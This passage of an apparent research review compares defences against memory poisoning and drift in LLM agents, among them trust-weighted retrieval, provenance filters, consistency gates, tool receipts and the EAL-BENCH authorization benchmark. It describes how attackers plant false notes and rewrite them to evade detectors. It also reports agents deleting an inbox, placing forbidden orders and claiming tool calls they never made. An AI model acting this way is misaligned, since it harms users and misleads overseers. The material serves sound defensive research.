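Aegis shipped with $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, so an advantage of 0.175 was enough for a false note to outrank genuine evidence. The false notes reused the wording of the question, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. They still ranked first for 87% of questions, and accuracy was 31.7%, only two more correct answers out of 120 than without trust ranking.

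Karunanidhi then changed the weights to $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, and a false note ranked first for only 2% of questions.

In this test, however, the untrusted notes were exactly the false ones. To separate the two properties, Karunanidhi built two more stores. One also contained harmless untrusted notes. The other contained no false notes, and its untrusted notes held the evidence for the answers.

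| What was untrusted | Accuracy with trust ranking off | Accuracy with the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false notes | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false notes and 18.7% of the store that was harmless | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The evidence for the answers | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the store with harmless untrusted notes, about 94% of the notes labelled untrusted were genuine, so flagging all of them would have had a precision of about 6%. The label's likelihood ratio was about 5. The larger weight still more than doubled accuracy, which was possible because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained evidence for an answer. Ranking them lower lost no evidence and removed clutter, so Karunanidhi treats the 70% as an upper bound.

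When the evidence itself was untrusted, the larger weight removed all of it from the retrieved notes. The agent lost 98 correct answers and gained none. In 96% of cases it said it couldn't answer. That is safer than answering wrongly, but it still makes the memory useless. The evidence disappeared because, with the larger weight, the formula ranks an internal note with a similarity of only 0.46 above an untrusted note that matches the question perfectly. A history of 250 exchanges on related topics will usually contain enough such internal notes to fill all 15 places.

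The penalty also excluded honest untrusted text more than false text. In the original test, false notes still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text under the larger weight, while none of the honest untrusted evidence was retrieved, because nobody had written it to resemble the question.

Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work well, because the advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between notes. That is plausible, but the experiments covered only two settings. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved notes can be untrusted, so that untrusted notes can neither take over the context nor disappear from it, but has not built or tested this.

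### What the attack shows about drift

The fall from 86% to 4% applies most directly to drift, because that store contained no attack. An agent that learns much of what it needs from email, web pages or other people's documents could lose that knowledge in the same way. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional: an agent with 10% of its evidence in untrusted notes would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

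Screening should fail here too, because a miscopied invoice total contains no command for a scanner to detect.

The size of the damage from the attack is a poorer guide to the harm honest errors would do, because the attacker knew the questions in advance, wrote three false notes for each and phrased them to rank highly. Honest errors have none of these advantages, but a bad summary may replace the only correct record, whereas the attack left the genuine evidence in the store.

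The gains from trust ranking carry over least, because they depended on all the false notes coming through an untrusted channel. If the assistant had made a mistake in the genuine conversation, Aegis would have stored the mistake as internal and ranked it above correct information from outside.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a defence for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, scores each document by adding 0.45 times its provenance, 0.35 times its consistency with the other documents and 0.20 times its relevance. It drops documents that score below 0.35. Provenance has the largest weight because the designers consider a correctly assigned source label the strongest signal available. Relevance has the smallest because attackers try to maximise it. With these weights, a document with full marks for provenance is kept however badly it conflicts with the others. This protects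 genuine documents from attempts to discredit them, as long as the attacker can't fake the label, but it also protects honest mistakes from trusted sources.

### Approved and signed documents

Another way to use origin is to let a model read only documents from an approved list. Few researchers have studied such protections. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts four works mainly about protecting a document collection or tracing bad answers back to it, far fewer than the works about attacking one.

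*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on British building rules, describes a test of filtering by origin. The software used a list of approved documents, with a code computed from the exact contents of each, and removed passages from any document that wasn't on the list. The filter never judged what a document said, but accuracy rose from 42% to 86% on 72 questions that a simulated attacker had targeted.

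The thesis also tested a content check, which withheld an answer unless the cited passages clearly supported it. Used alone, it refused 72% of the targeted questions and cut accuracy on the other questions from 90% to 15%. It refused only because it found no confirmation, never because it identified a contradiction. The thesis recommends tuning such a check on ordinary questions first, so this result reflects one badly calibrated check more than content checks in general.

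The test was easier for the approved list, because the list included every genuine document and none of the planted ones. To test a genuine document that nobody had approved yet, He added a real 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with the amendment on the list, and 17 with the amendment present but not on the list. The filter did no damage here only because the amendment's wording still reached the model by another route. The software, LightRAG, also builds a graph of topics and relationships, with short descriptions that don't record which document they came from. These descriptions carried the amendment's wording to the model, along with some of the attacker's text.

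Other questions tested the system with no attacker, on collections of 70 and 192 official documents. In one of five questions on each collection, it presented a rule that was not yet in force as current. It also failed both questions about which document a value came from. These are very small numbers, but they show a kind of error that an approved list can't catch, since all the documents are genuine.

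Digital signatures have the same limitation. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) considers an insider who changes a number in a government document and signs the result with a valid key. If every document has a valid signature, whether or not its numbers are right, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1. The insider's attack resembles drift more than an outsider's planted document does, because the source is trusted and only the number is wrong.

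Patil created 430 altered dollar amounts from real American tax publications. Software that extracted each amount and compared it with other passages about the same item caught all 430. A detector that compared passages by overall meaning missed 82%, because a changed number hardly affects that comparison. In one example, raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity between the two versions at 0.9998, where 1 means identical.

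The tests behind these figures favoured the content check in two ways. Patil altered only amounts that appeared in at least two passages, whereas an agent may have only one record of an invoice total. The test for false positives used 100 general encyclopedia passages without tax figures, so the software had nothing to compare, and the test doesn't show how often the check would flag a correct amount.

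### When someone adapts to the detector

The strongest argument for checking origin is that an attacker controls the text of a planted note but not the label the runtime gives it. Anyone who knows how a content check works can rewrite a note until it passes, and can do so again after each improvement to the check.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured part of this effect with eight models, each of which also judged whether its stored notes looked malicious. One model flagged nothing. For the other seven, almost no blatant attacks succeeded, but on average about 9% succeeded when the attacker disguised them, and about 12% when the attacker added forged confirmations.

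Louck tested attacks that hid a note's origin, for example by having the agent summarise an attacker's web page in its own words. Louck varied how suspicious a note had to look before the judge blocked it. The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. Among the settings that allowed every legitimate action, the best one let 26% of attacks succeed.

Louck's own system classifies each note by the channel through which it arrives, which the runtime records, and ignores the note's content. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted note stays untrusted. An untrusted note can't determine a payment or a data transfer unless two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves that specific action. None of 4,032 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. But Louck assumes that the runtime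 labels every channel correctly, and the system protects only actions with consequences, so false notes could still influence the agent's answers.

The argument about adaptation doesn't apply when there is no attacker. If a content check catches 60% of an agent's summarising errors, nobody studies the 40% it misses in order to produce more like them. The check's recall may change when the developers switch models or the agent takes on different work, but it won't fall because someone has learned to evade the check.

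In Patil's tests, when an attacker knew how the software extracted amounts, 43 of 139 attempts got through, all by writing numbers in forms the software couldn't read, such as "$15.5K" or "fifteen thousand five hundred". An agent might also write "€4.7K" out of habit, but its developers could count how often that happens and update the software to read that format, without anyone inventing a new one in response.

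Origin labels are much less useful for detecting false content when there is no attacker, because honest errors can also come through channels that outsiders can't reach. Their remaining advantage is speed. In Louck's tests, checking a label took about a millionth of a second, while asking a model to judge the content took about two seconds.

Even without an attacker, an agent can adapt to a detector if developers train it on the detector's results. Yang and colleagues trained TrustMem partly on scores from a model that verified each change to its memory. Such training rewards any note the verifier accepts, so an agent could learn to make the errors the verifier misses. Developers who train on one check therefore need a different check to measure the remaining errors.

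## Checking notes against facts, other notes and their sources

A label showing where a note came from can't reveal that the agent miscopied a number from a trusted invoice. To find that error, a person or program has to compare the note with other text. That text can be facts from outside the agent, other notes, the note's source, or the runtime's log of the agent's actions. The choice of text largely determines which errors the check can find.

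### Outside facts

Journalists check a claim by looking for independent evidence, and Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, proposes that agents do the same with the documents they retrieve. The paper is mainly about attackers who mislead an agent with false statements instead of hidden commands. But it also covers rumours and other documents that are false without anyone meaning to deceive. The proposed procedure has five steps:

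1. Choose which claims to check. Searching for evidence is expensive, so the agent concentrates on claims where an error would do harm and uses cheaper tests for the rest.
2. Search for evidence, including earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur.
3. Assess how reliable the sources are.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a fixed rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
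5. Explain the decision to the user.

The third step adds origin to a content check, and Schlichtkrull's experiment tested information about content and origin separately and together. It used 60 fictional cases of misleading documents, ten each on charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. In each case, a model decided whether to include the document in a summary for its user. In some runs, its input also contained a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of the source, or both.

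| Information added | Misleading documents passed on, average of 19 models |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Refutation | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

The warning worked better than the refutation in all 19 models. This is weak evidence for judging by origin because the test included no honest documents, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Each warning was also justified, since Schlichtkrull knew that the document was misleading. The models were given the refutations too, so the experiment measures how well they use correct evidence, not how well they find it. According to Schlichtkrull, the best automated fact-checkers of the time were correct on 60% to 65% of real claims.

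A search would find nothing to check much of an agent's memory against, because nobody publishes details like the total of a company's invoice or a user's new address. New public facts cause a similar problem. After a disaster, for example, people want to donate before reliable information about a new charity is available. The models relayed nearly every misleading charity document.

Agreement between several websites does not always confirm a claim, because websites copy each other. Three sites that carry the same news agency report should count as one source. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that groups near-identical pages before counting them. The software recognised every group of copies when about 15% of the wording had changed, 40% of groups when about 30% had changed, and none at about 45%. Even a check against public facts therefore depends partly on knowing where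 the evidence came from.

### Other notes in memory

An agent can also use what it already knows as the standard. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, built a filter that asks a model several times how strongly a text supports a new note, then stores the note only if the average score is high enough:

$$\hat p(m\mid c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k, \qquad \text{store } m \text{ if } \hat p(m\mid c)\ge\tau$$

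Here $m$ is the note and $c$ is the text used for comparison. Each score $s_k$ runs from 0, for a note that the text contradicts or doesn't support, to 1, for a fully supported note. The recommended settings are $K=5$ and $\tau=0.7$. With these settings, the filter stores a note with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.8, but not one with scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.6.

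Zhang and Li tested the filter on three sets of facts, half of them false. The comparison text was not the same kind of text in each set. In the synthetic test it was the passage the fact came from, which makes this a support check. In the two tests on real conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, the filter searched the agent's memory for related notes. These are the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B:

| Test | Compared with | False share of stored facts | Correct facts stored | False facts stored |
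|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Source passage | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| LoCoMo | Memory | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| MSC | Memory | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Without the filter, the false share was 50% in every test.

The whole difference can't be credited to the use of the source. The synthetic test had only five short passages, such as a recipe and a library record, and the same model helped write the facts and then checked them. Some false facts were also easy to spot, because one method of making them replaced a name with a placeholder and another added a clause stating that the fact was incorrect. Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% as an upper bound on performance.

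The conversation tests were more realistic, but they also gave the filter an advantage because the researchers put the correct version of every fact into memory beforehand. The filter still rejected 42% of the correct facts on LoCoMo, mainly those stated indirectly or spread over many messages. In one case, it rejected a true statement about a man's visit to a car show because memory held only a longer sentence about someone else's interest in engineering.

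Some of the apparent misses were true notes that the test counted as false. For example, the researchers had changed the date of a dance class, but the agent's note left out the date and recorded only that two friends had attended a class together. A better model also helped. With Llama 3.3 70B, the false share on LoCoMo was 19%, and the filter kept 68% of the correct facts.

None of these tests started with a memory that already held the wrong version. With such a memory, the filter could accept the error and reject the correction, as the majority gate did in the copying loop. A filter that accepted only what memory already supports would also reject every new fact.

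Five queries took between 0.26 and 0.36 seconds per fact. Extra queries made little difference to the false share. With a looser threshold, Qwen2.5-32B's false share on the synthetic test was 6.9% after one query and 5.6% after ten. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced it more, from 6.9% to 1.2%. A model that misreads a passage probably misreads it the same way each time, and averaging can't correct that.

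Comparing notes also works poorly for outdated facts, such as the old catering bill. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent notices that a new observation has made an older memory obsolete, even though the two are worded differently and nobody has linked them. The agent should then revise any other memories that depended on the old one. For example, if a user who cycles to work mentions a new job in another country, the agent should recheck its notes about the commute, the office and perhaps the home address. Most earlier benchmarks tested only whether an agent could recover old information, so an agent could get a perfect score and still use an outdated address.

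### Summaries that look harmless

Some detectors look only for suspicious features in a note's text, without comparing the note with anything else. In Karunanidhi's test, this kind of screening refused none of 360 false notes. Summarising can also make this approach less reliable by removing the features the detector looks for.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, showed this with hostile language rather than false statements. They used GPT-4o mini to simulate 200 pairs of online discussions. In each pair, they told the first agent to give a hostile response to a post in one version and a constructive response in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary. A standard classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning.

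Every summary passed, but agents that saw only the summary still wrote more toxic replies when the discussion had started with hostility. The gap was 0.097 on the researchers' main measure, which covers replies written after a summary that passed, and only 0.012 averaged over all later replies. The gap also varied by model. When agents saw the previous message as well, it was 0.140 with GPT-4o mini and 0.015 with Llama 3.1 8B.

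The timing of the check mattered more than its method. Rewriting suspicious summaries reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, whereas cleaning hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced it to less than 0.001. Factual errors may follow a similar pattern, because once a summary has dropped a word such as "probably", a checker can find the loss only by comparing the summary with the original message.

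### The source of a claim

If the runtime has recorded where a claim came from, a checker can reopen the source text. In *ProvenanceGuard*, Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The checker relies on a log that keeps the full output of each tool call and an identifier for its source.

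The identifiers matter when an answer combines several sources. Suppose a medical agent cites a patient's chart for the claim that a drug reduces mortality. A study the agent retrieved supports the claim, but the chart doesn't contain it. A check that pools all the retrieved text will accept the claim even though it is attributed to the wrong source.

The system first splits an answer into individual claims. It converts each claim into a list of numbers $q$ that represents its meaning, and does the same for the passages of every source. If $r_s$ is the average for source $s$, the system selects

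$$\hat s=\arg\max_s \cos(q,r_s)$$

which is the source whose average points in the direction closest to that of the claim. A language model trained to recognise whether one text implies another then compares the claim with this source. Important values, such as numbers and dates, also have to appear in it. A classifier combines these signals into a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Finally, software compares the selected source with the one that the answer names.

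For the invoice agent, the similarity step would probably select the right invoice, and the test for exact values would then find that €4,118 does not appear in it. NeuroTaint measured only influence and had no such test.

Alvarez and colleagues evaluated the system on 361 claims from 40 recorded runs of a medical agent. Models labelled the claims and human experts reviewed the labels. The agent made the errors itself, so this test is more relevant to drift than one with planted errors. The system flagged 138 of 139 unsupported claims, but also 67 of 222 supported ones. A checker called MiniCheck, which pools all the evidence, flagged 135 unsupported claims and about 71 supported ones. The difference could be due to chance, so keeping the sources separate did little to improve detection of unsupported claims.

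The system should be useful for detecting wrong attributions, but the recorded runs couldn't measure this because each used a single family of sources. The researchers therefore planted 50 attribution errors, all obvious swaps between a patient's chart and the medical literature, and the system caught all of them. In another test, where many sources covered similar topics, the system identified the right source for only 50% of claims.

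That test also showed that the component that splits answers into claims kept values exactly in only 56% of the matched claims that contained any. If the component drops or changes an invoice total, the later steps can't check that total.

The system also lost many useful answers. It blocked 173 of 281 complete answers. It eventually produced an acceptable version of each, but in 144 cases it did so by replacing the content it couldn't verify with a cautious response that made no claim.

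### The evidence for an action

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a different system, also called ProvenanceGuard, which checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out. It is designed to catch honest misunderstandings rather than attacks. For example, an agent might propose sending Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him.

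The system asks a model three questions in turn and blocks the action at the first failure:

1. Is this tool suitable for the current part of the task?
2. Can the details of the action, such as the recipient and amount, be derived from the user's request or from earlier tool results, and do they fit the task?
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action?

The model doesn't see the proposed action when it answers the third question, so it can't simply justify the agent's choice. If the user wrote only "handle it" about a payment request, both paying and declining would be reasonable, so the agent should ask the user. The system doesn't trace text the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email.

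The researchers tested ten models on two sets of recorded runs and compared the system with simply asking the same model whether an action was misaligned. The first set used Agent-SafetyBench tasks with missing information. GPT-5 carried out the tasks, and two of the researchers labelled 148 runs as misaligned and 35 as acceptable. The second set came from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks with known correct actions, and had 62 runs with a wrong action and 326 successful ones.

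| Test | Measure | Direct question | Three-stage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Misaligned runs missed | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Acceptable runs interrupted | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| WorkBench | Wrong runs missed | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| WorkBench | Successful runs interrupted | 30.5% | 12.8% |

On WorkBench, the check improved both measures on average, but not for every model. With the check, the share of wrong runs that GPT-5 missed rose from 2% to 7%, while the share of successful runs it interrupted fell from 45% to 13%. The very low miss rate on Agent-SafetyBench applies mainly to vague requests, because they made up most of that test. The 35 acceptable runs are also too few to tell whether the extra interruptions were due to chance.

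Looking for evidence in the context won't catch an error that is already there. If the invoice agent proposes to pay €4,118 and the only figure in its context is its own miscopied note, the second stage would accept the amount because it is traceable. She and colleagues mention long-term memory as evidence that future versions could use. Such a version would have to trace a note back to the invoice, or it could accept the agent's own mistake as evidence.

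A record of where a note came from can be useful even if it doesn't predict whether the note is wrong. It identifies the source text, and comparing the note with that text shows whether they match. This can work with either a trusted invoice or an anonymous web page. But checking a note against its source requires provenance tracking. If the agent has compacted its context, discarded the invoice and kept no link to it, the check can't run.

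### Receipts for tool calls

Sometimes an agent reports an action it never took, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The runtime has a record of which tools it ran, so the report can be checked even though there is no source document to reopen. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this record in a system called NabaOS.

For every tool call, the runtime creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts, such as the sender of an email. The receipt also contains a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code computed from the data, so changing the data changes the code. The runtime signs the receipt with a key that the model can't access.

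When the model writes its answer, it must label each claim by type, such as a direct tool result, an inference or a statement from an outside source, and cite the relevant receipt. Software then compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from Alice but the receipt shows three, the software flags the claim.

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages. A third of them were correct. The others contained planted errors, with 200 examples of each type:

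| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool result | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A cited web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal their average, which is 87%. The planted errors were also simple changes to otherwise correct answers, such as replacing a 3 with a 5. The system depends partly on the model supplying the required marks, which models did in 85% to 92% of answers.

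The test also measured how accuracy varied with a claim's origin. Claims that NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and Basu attributes most of the remaining errors to wrong data from the tool. Claims that rested only on the model's own knowledge were correct 71.2% of the time. Missing tool evidence was therefore a warning sign, but a rule that discarded all such claims would have removed about five correct claims for every two wrong ones.

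Maxwell's Epistemic Guard applies the same idea to completed actions. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools, signs the receipts, and records whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. A small language model then looks for claims of completed actions in the agent's reply. Each claim needs a receipt for a successful call of the right kind, with the same file or address if the reply names one.

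Maxwell first tested this on 250 fixed examples, where the software caught 97% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable replies. In 100 of these examples the agent had no tools, so there were no receipts to match. A more informative test used 60 live runs, in which two models wrote their own replies after tool calls. Maxwell deliberately made some of the calls fail. The software caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies, or 38%. In seven of the 13, the agent had honestly reported a failed attempt. The other six involved tools whose names the software didn't recognise. Using the receipts raised the share of correct verdicts in the live runs from 58% to 77%.

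Epistemic Guard also controls what enters memory, using origin alone. It refuses to store the model's own narration or untrusted tool output as fact. In the test it blocked all 100 unauthorised notes, half of which had forged signatures, and accepted all 200 authorised ones. The test showed that the software enforces the rule, but didn't measure whether the accepted notes were true.

### How many warnings would be correct

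The share of wrong items varied widely between tests, so the checks' precision is hard to compare. The table below uses each check's detection and false-positive rates to calculate its precision if 10% of items were wrong, the error rate of derived notes in the previous section's worked example.

| Check | Errors in the test | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged | Precision at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
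| ConsistencyGate, LoCoMo | Planted | 70% | 42% | 16% |
| ConsistencyGate, MSC | Planted | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| Source check, medical answers | The agent's own | 99% | 30% | 27% |
| Three-stage action check, WorkBench | The agent's own | 83% | 13% | 42% |
| NabaOS | Planted | 87% | 4% | 71% |
| Epistemic Guard, live runs | The agent's own, some after forced failures | 96% | 38% | 22% |

The rows can be compared with the simplest origin rule, which is to flag every derived note. That rule would have a precision of 10% and would catch every error among those notes, with almost no computation. All the content checks are more precise, but ConsistencyGate on LoCoMo is only slightly better and misses 30% of the errors. The rows can't be used to rank the systems against each other, because some checked single claims and others checked whole answers or actions.

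Most of these checks would produce more false warnings than true ones. The agent should therefore usually respond to a warning by rereading the source or asking the user, rather than deleting the note.

### Errors that remain hidden

The next table applies the four kinds of comparison to errors from ordinary use. It assumes that each check works as intended and that the runtime has kept the necessary records.

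| Error | Outside facts | Other notes | Recorded source | Tool receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's email recommends the wrong software version | Found | Found if another note has the right version | Missed | Missed |
| The agent miscopies an invoice total | Missed | Found if another note has the right total | Found | Found if the receipt lists the total |
| The supplier misprints the total | Missed | Found if memory holds the agreed price | Missed | Missed |
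| A catering bill still assumes the old number of guests | Missed | Found if the check connects the bill with the new number | Missed | Missed |
| The agent invents a reason for a user's move | Missed | Usually missed | Found | Missed |
| The agent reports an email it never sent | Missed | Usually missed | No source to check | Found |
| The agent applies a leisure preference to work | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

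The supplier's misprint passes both checks that depend on recorded origin, because the note matches the invoice and the receipt correctly shows what the tool returned. Only independent information, such as the order confirmation, can reveal the mistake.

A source check can even flag a correction as unsupported. Suppose the user notices the misprint and tells the agent the real price. If the agent updates the price in its note but still cites only the invoice, the new price won't match the cited source. To avoid this, the runtime has to add the user's message to the note's sources and record that the user's price replaces the one on the invoice.

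## Filtering by source when an agent keeps track of permissions

Permissions should be the best case for judging notes by origin, because a purchase is allowed only if someone with the right to approve it has done so, whereas a colleague without that right can still correctly report an invoice total. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested a filter based on this idea, without an attacker. Their benchmark, EAL-BENCH, measures false authority, which occurs when memory contains a permission that nobody entitled to grant it ever granted, or that the person who granted it has since withdrawn. "Laundering" here means an ordinary memory error, though security researchers also use the word for attacks.

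Memory can also lose a restriction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but lost her instruction to ask first when working on the real one. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure. An email agent made no unauthorized deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the user's restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. Filtering notes by source can't help here, because the restriction is missing from the notes.

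### The writer, the executor and the ledger

Each EAL-BENCH case is a made-up company history of 5 to 18 blocks of messages. A model called the writer turns the history into a memory. A second model, the executor, later receives that memory and a request, but not the history, and decides whether to act. A hidden program, the ledger, replays only the valid grants, changes and revocations to work out what is allowed.

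In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, TableWorks, for up to $6,000, then later narrows this to lunches. The company's bookkeeping software then lists TableWorks under "lunches and reception refreshments". That is only a category for filing expenses, but the writer adds reception refreshments to the permission. When a $6,000 order for reception refreshments arrives, the ledger forbids it but the memory allows it, and the executor places it. The benchmark pairs this request with an otherwise identical one for lunches, which is allowed. It has 132 such pairs across procurement, cybersecurity and finance, each differing in one detail.

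Let $F$ mean that memory wrongly allows a forbidden request, and $G$ that the executor carries it out. Among forbidden requests,

$$P(G) = P(F)\,P(G\mid F) + P(\text{not }F)\,P(G\mid \text{not }F)$$

The first term is the harm caused through memory. The second covers executors that overstep without a false permission. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies this separate problem by offering agents forbidden shortcuts. To keep the second term small, Cerruti and colleagues used only executors that made no mistakes on these requests when their memory was correct.

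### Updating a memory block by block

Seven models served as writers and two as executors, with three repetitions. Some writers read the whole history at once, while others read it incrementally, seeing only their previous memory and the newest block. The memory was either free text or a typed record with fixed fields, such as vendor, amount and expiry date. The middle columns show the percentage of forbidden requests that the executors carried out.

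| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | Allowed requests carried out, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 97.4 |
| Free text, incremental | 16.5 | 6.1 | 22.0 | 90.2 |
| Typed, whole history | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| Typed, incremental | 26.6 | 10.5 | 45.9 | 94.5 |

Incremental updating was much worse in every domain. Typed fields let the researchers compare each memory with the ledger before any action, but they didn't prevent errors. In typed incremental memories, false authority affected 25.9% of forbidden requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. These rates were almost the same as the rates of forbidden actions.

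To confirm that memory was the cause, the researchers replaced memories that contained false authority with correct ones and reran the same requests. The executors carried out the forbidden request in 99.0% of trials with the faulty memory and in 1 of 390 with the correct one. Switching between the two executors changed the rate of forbidden actions by less than one percentage point in each domain. An executor that follows its memory can't detect this kind of error, so a check has to examine the memory itself.

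### Misread restatements and failed updates

Most failures in procurement and finance began when someone without authority repeated or implied an old permission. In one case, the approver had limited a buyer to $9,500 of computing and storage. Two system messages then reported that a data migration had imported the original figure of $18,000. The writer raised the limit to $18,000 and added managed support. It cited three messages, none of which came from the approver, and the executor then placed two forbidden orders.

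A test of this cause used 108 generated procurement histories, in groups of three that differed only in the number of later restatements. False authority affected 0.5% of forbidden requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. The restatements therefore caused the errors, though increasing them from two to four did not raise the error rate further.

Most cybersecurity failures came from rejected memory updates. A duty officer would replace the whole list of permissions, but the writer's update was malformed or too long, so the memory software rejected it. After a second failed attempt, the software kept the previous memory, including permissions the officer had just revoked. In the runs without feedback from the agent's log, this accounted for 503 of 529 cybersecurity failures, whereas misread restatements accounted for 815 of 819 failures in procurement and 442 of 464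 in finance. Model judges assigned most of these causes, but the rejected updates were identified from the software's own log.

### Feeding the agent's own log back

A working agent also records what it does, and those records can become part of the history. Cerruti and colleagues added a log line after each request, had the writer update its memory, and repeated the set of requests three times. A control group received the same number of updates with empty notices.

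The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 in the control group. In one case, the executor had correctly sent a forbidden $5,700 coffee order to a human for approval. The writer read the log line about this and created a permission for that exact order.

However, most of the damage was to allowed requests. By the third round, the executors carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer of them than in the control group, while forbidden actions rose by only 2.7 points. In cybersecurity, each memory started with an average of 7.8 genuine active permissions and ended with 4.4, compared with 5.8 in the control group. A source filter would delete all 171 invented permissions, but it couldn't restore the genuine ones that were lost.

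### What the source filter deleted and what it missed

The filter kept a permission only if every message it cited was visible and came from someone entitled to grant permissions. It didn't check the content of those messages. The table compares the filter with the other remedies, all starting from typed incremental memory. Each cell shows the percentage of forbidden requests carried out, then the percentage of allowed requests carried out.

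| Remedy | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 / 96.2 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 45.9 / 98.8 | 23.5 / 93.1 |
| Source filter | 7.0 / 12.8 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 1.2 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 53.2 |
| Event log | 9.2 / 92.1 | 11.6 / 77.5 | 4.9 / 24.4 | 9.3 / 68.6 |
| Written instruction | 8.5 / 98.5 | 20.4 / 78.7 | 11.8 / 99.4 | 15.0 / 89.1 |
| Extra field for free-text notes | 14.0 / 97.3 | 14.0 / 84.8 | 16.2 / 97.9 | 14.5 / 91.4 |
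| Rebuilding every three blocks | 5.6 / 96.6 | 6.6 / 92.7 | 0.7 / 98.8 | 4.9 / 95.2 |

The filter deleted many valid permissions because they cited messages from both approvers and other people. Suppose the memory correctly allows lunches from TableWorks and cites both the approver's decision and a colleague's message about next week's order. The colleague's message is harmless, but the filter applies the joining rule to citations, so it deletes the permission. The benchmark had told writers to link each record to the messages that support it, so a writer that cited more support was more likely to lose a valid record. Requiring only one citation from an approver would keep this permission, but it would also keep the false one for reception refreshments if that record still cited the original grant.

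In procurement and finance, the filter removed at least 96% of the false authority, but allowed actions fell by 87% in procurement and 72% in finance. If these drops roughly match the share of correct permissions the filter deleted, its likelihood ratio was only about 1.1 in procurement and 1.4 in finance, which means that citations to someone other than an approver were almost as common among correct permissions as among false ones.

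In cybersecurity, the filter deleted nothing because every record cited the duty officer, even though some of the permissions were out of date. If the officer revokes permission to patch a server and the agent fails to update its memory, the memory still contains the old permission with a genuine citation. A filter that checks only who wrote the cited message can't detect a wrong expiry date, a scope that is too broad or a missed revocation. The researchers examined nine distinct faulty memories that had passed the filter. All nine cited the right person, and seven still contained revoked permissions.

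Reopening the cited message wouldn't reveal a missed revocation either, since the officer did grant the permission. The check has to look for later messages. Failed updates are simpler to detect, because the runtime itself rejected the newest write. It could mark the memory as out of date without reading it, although EAL-BENCH didn't test such a warning.

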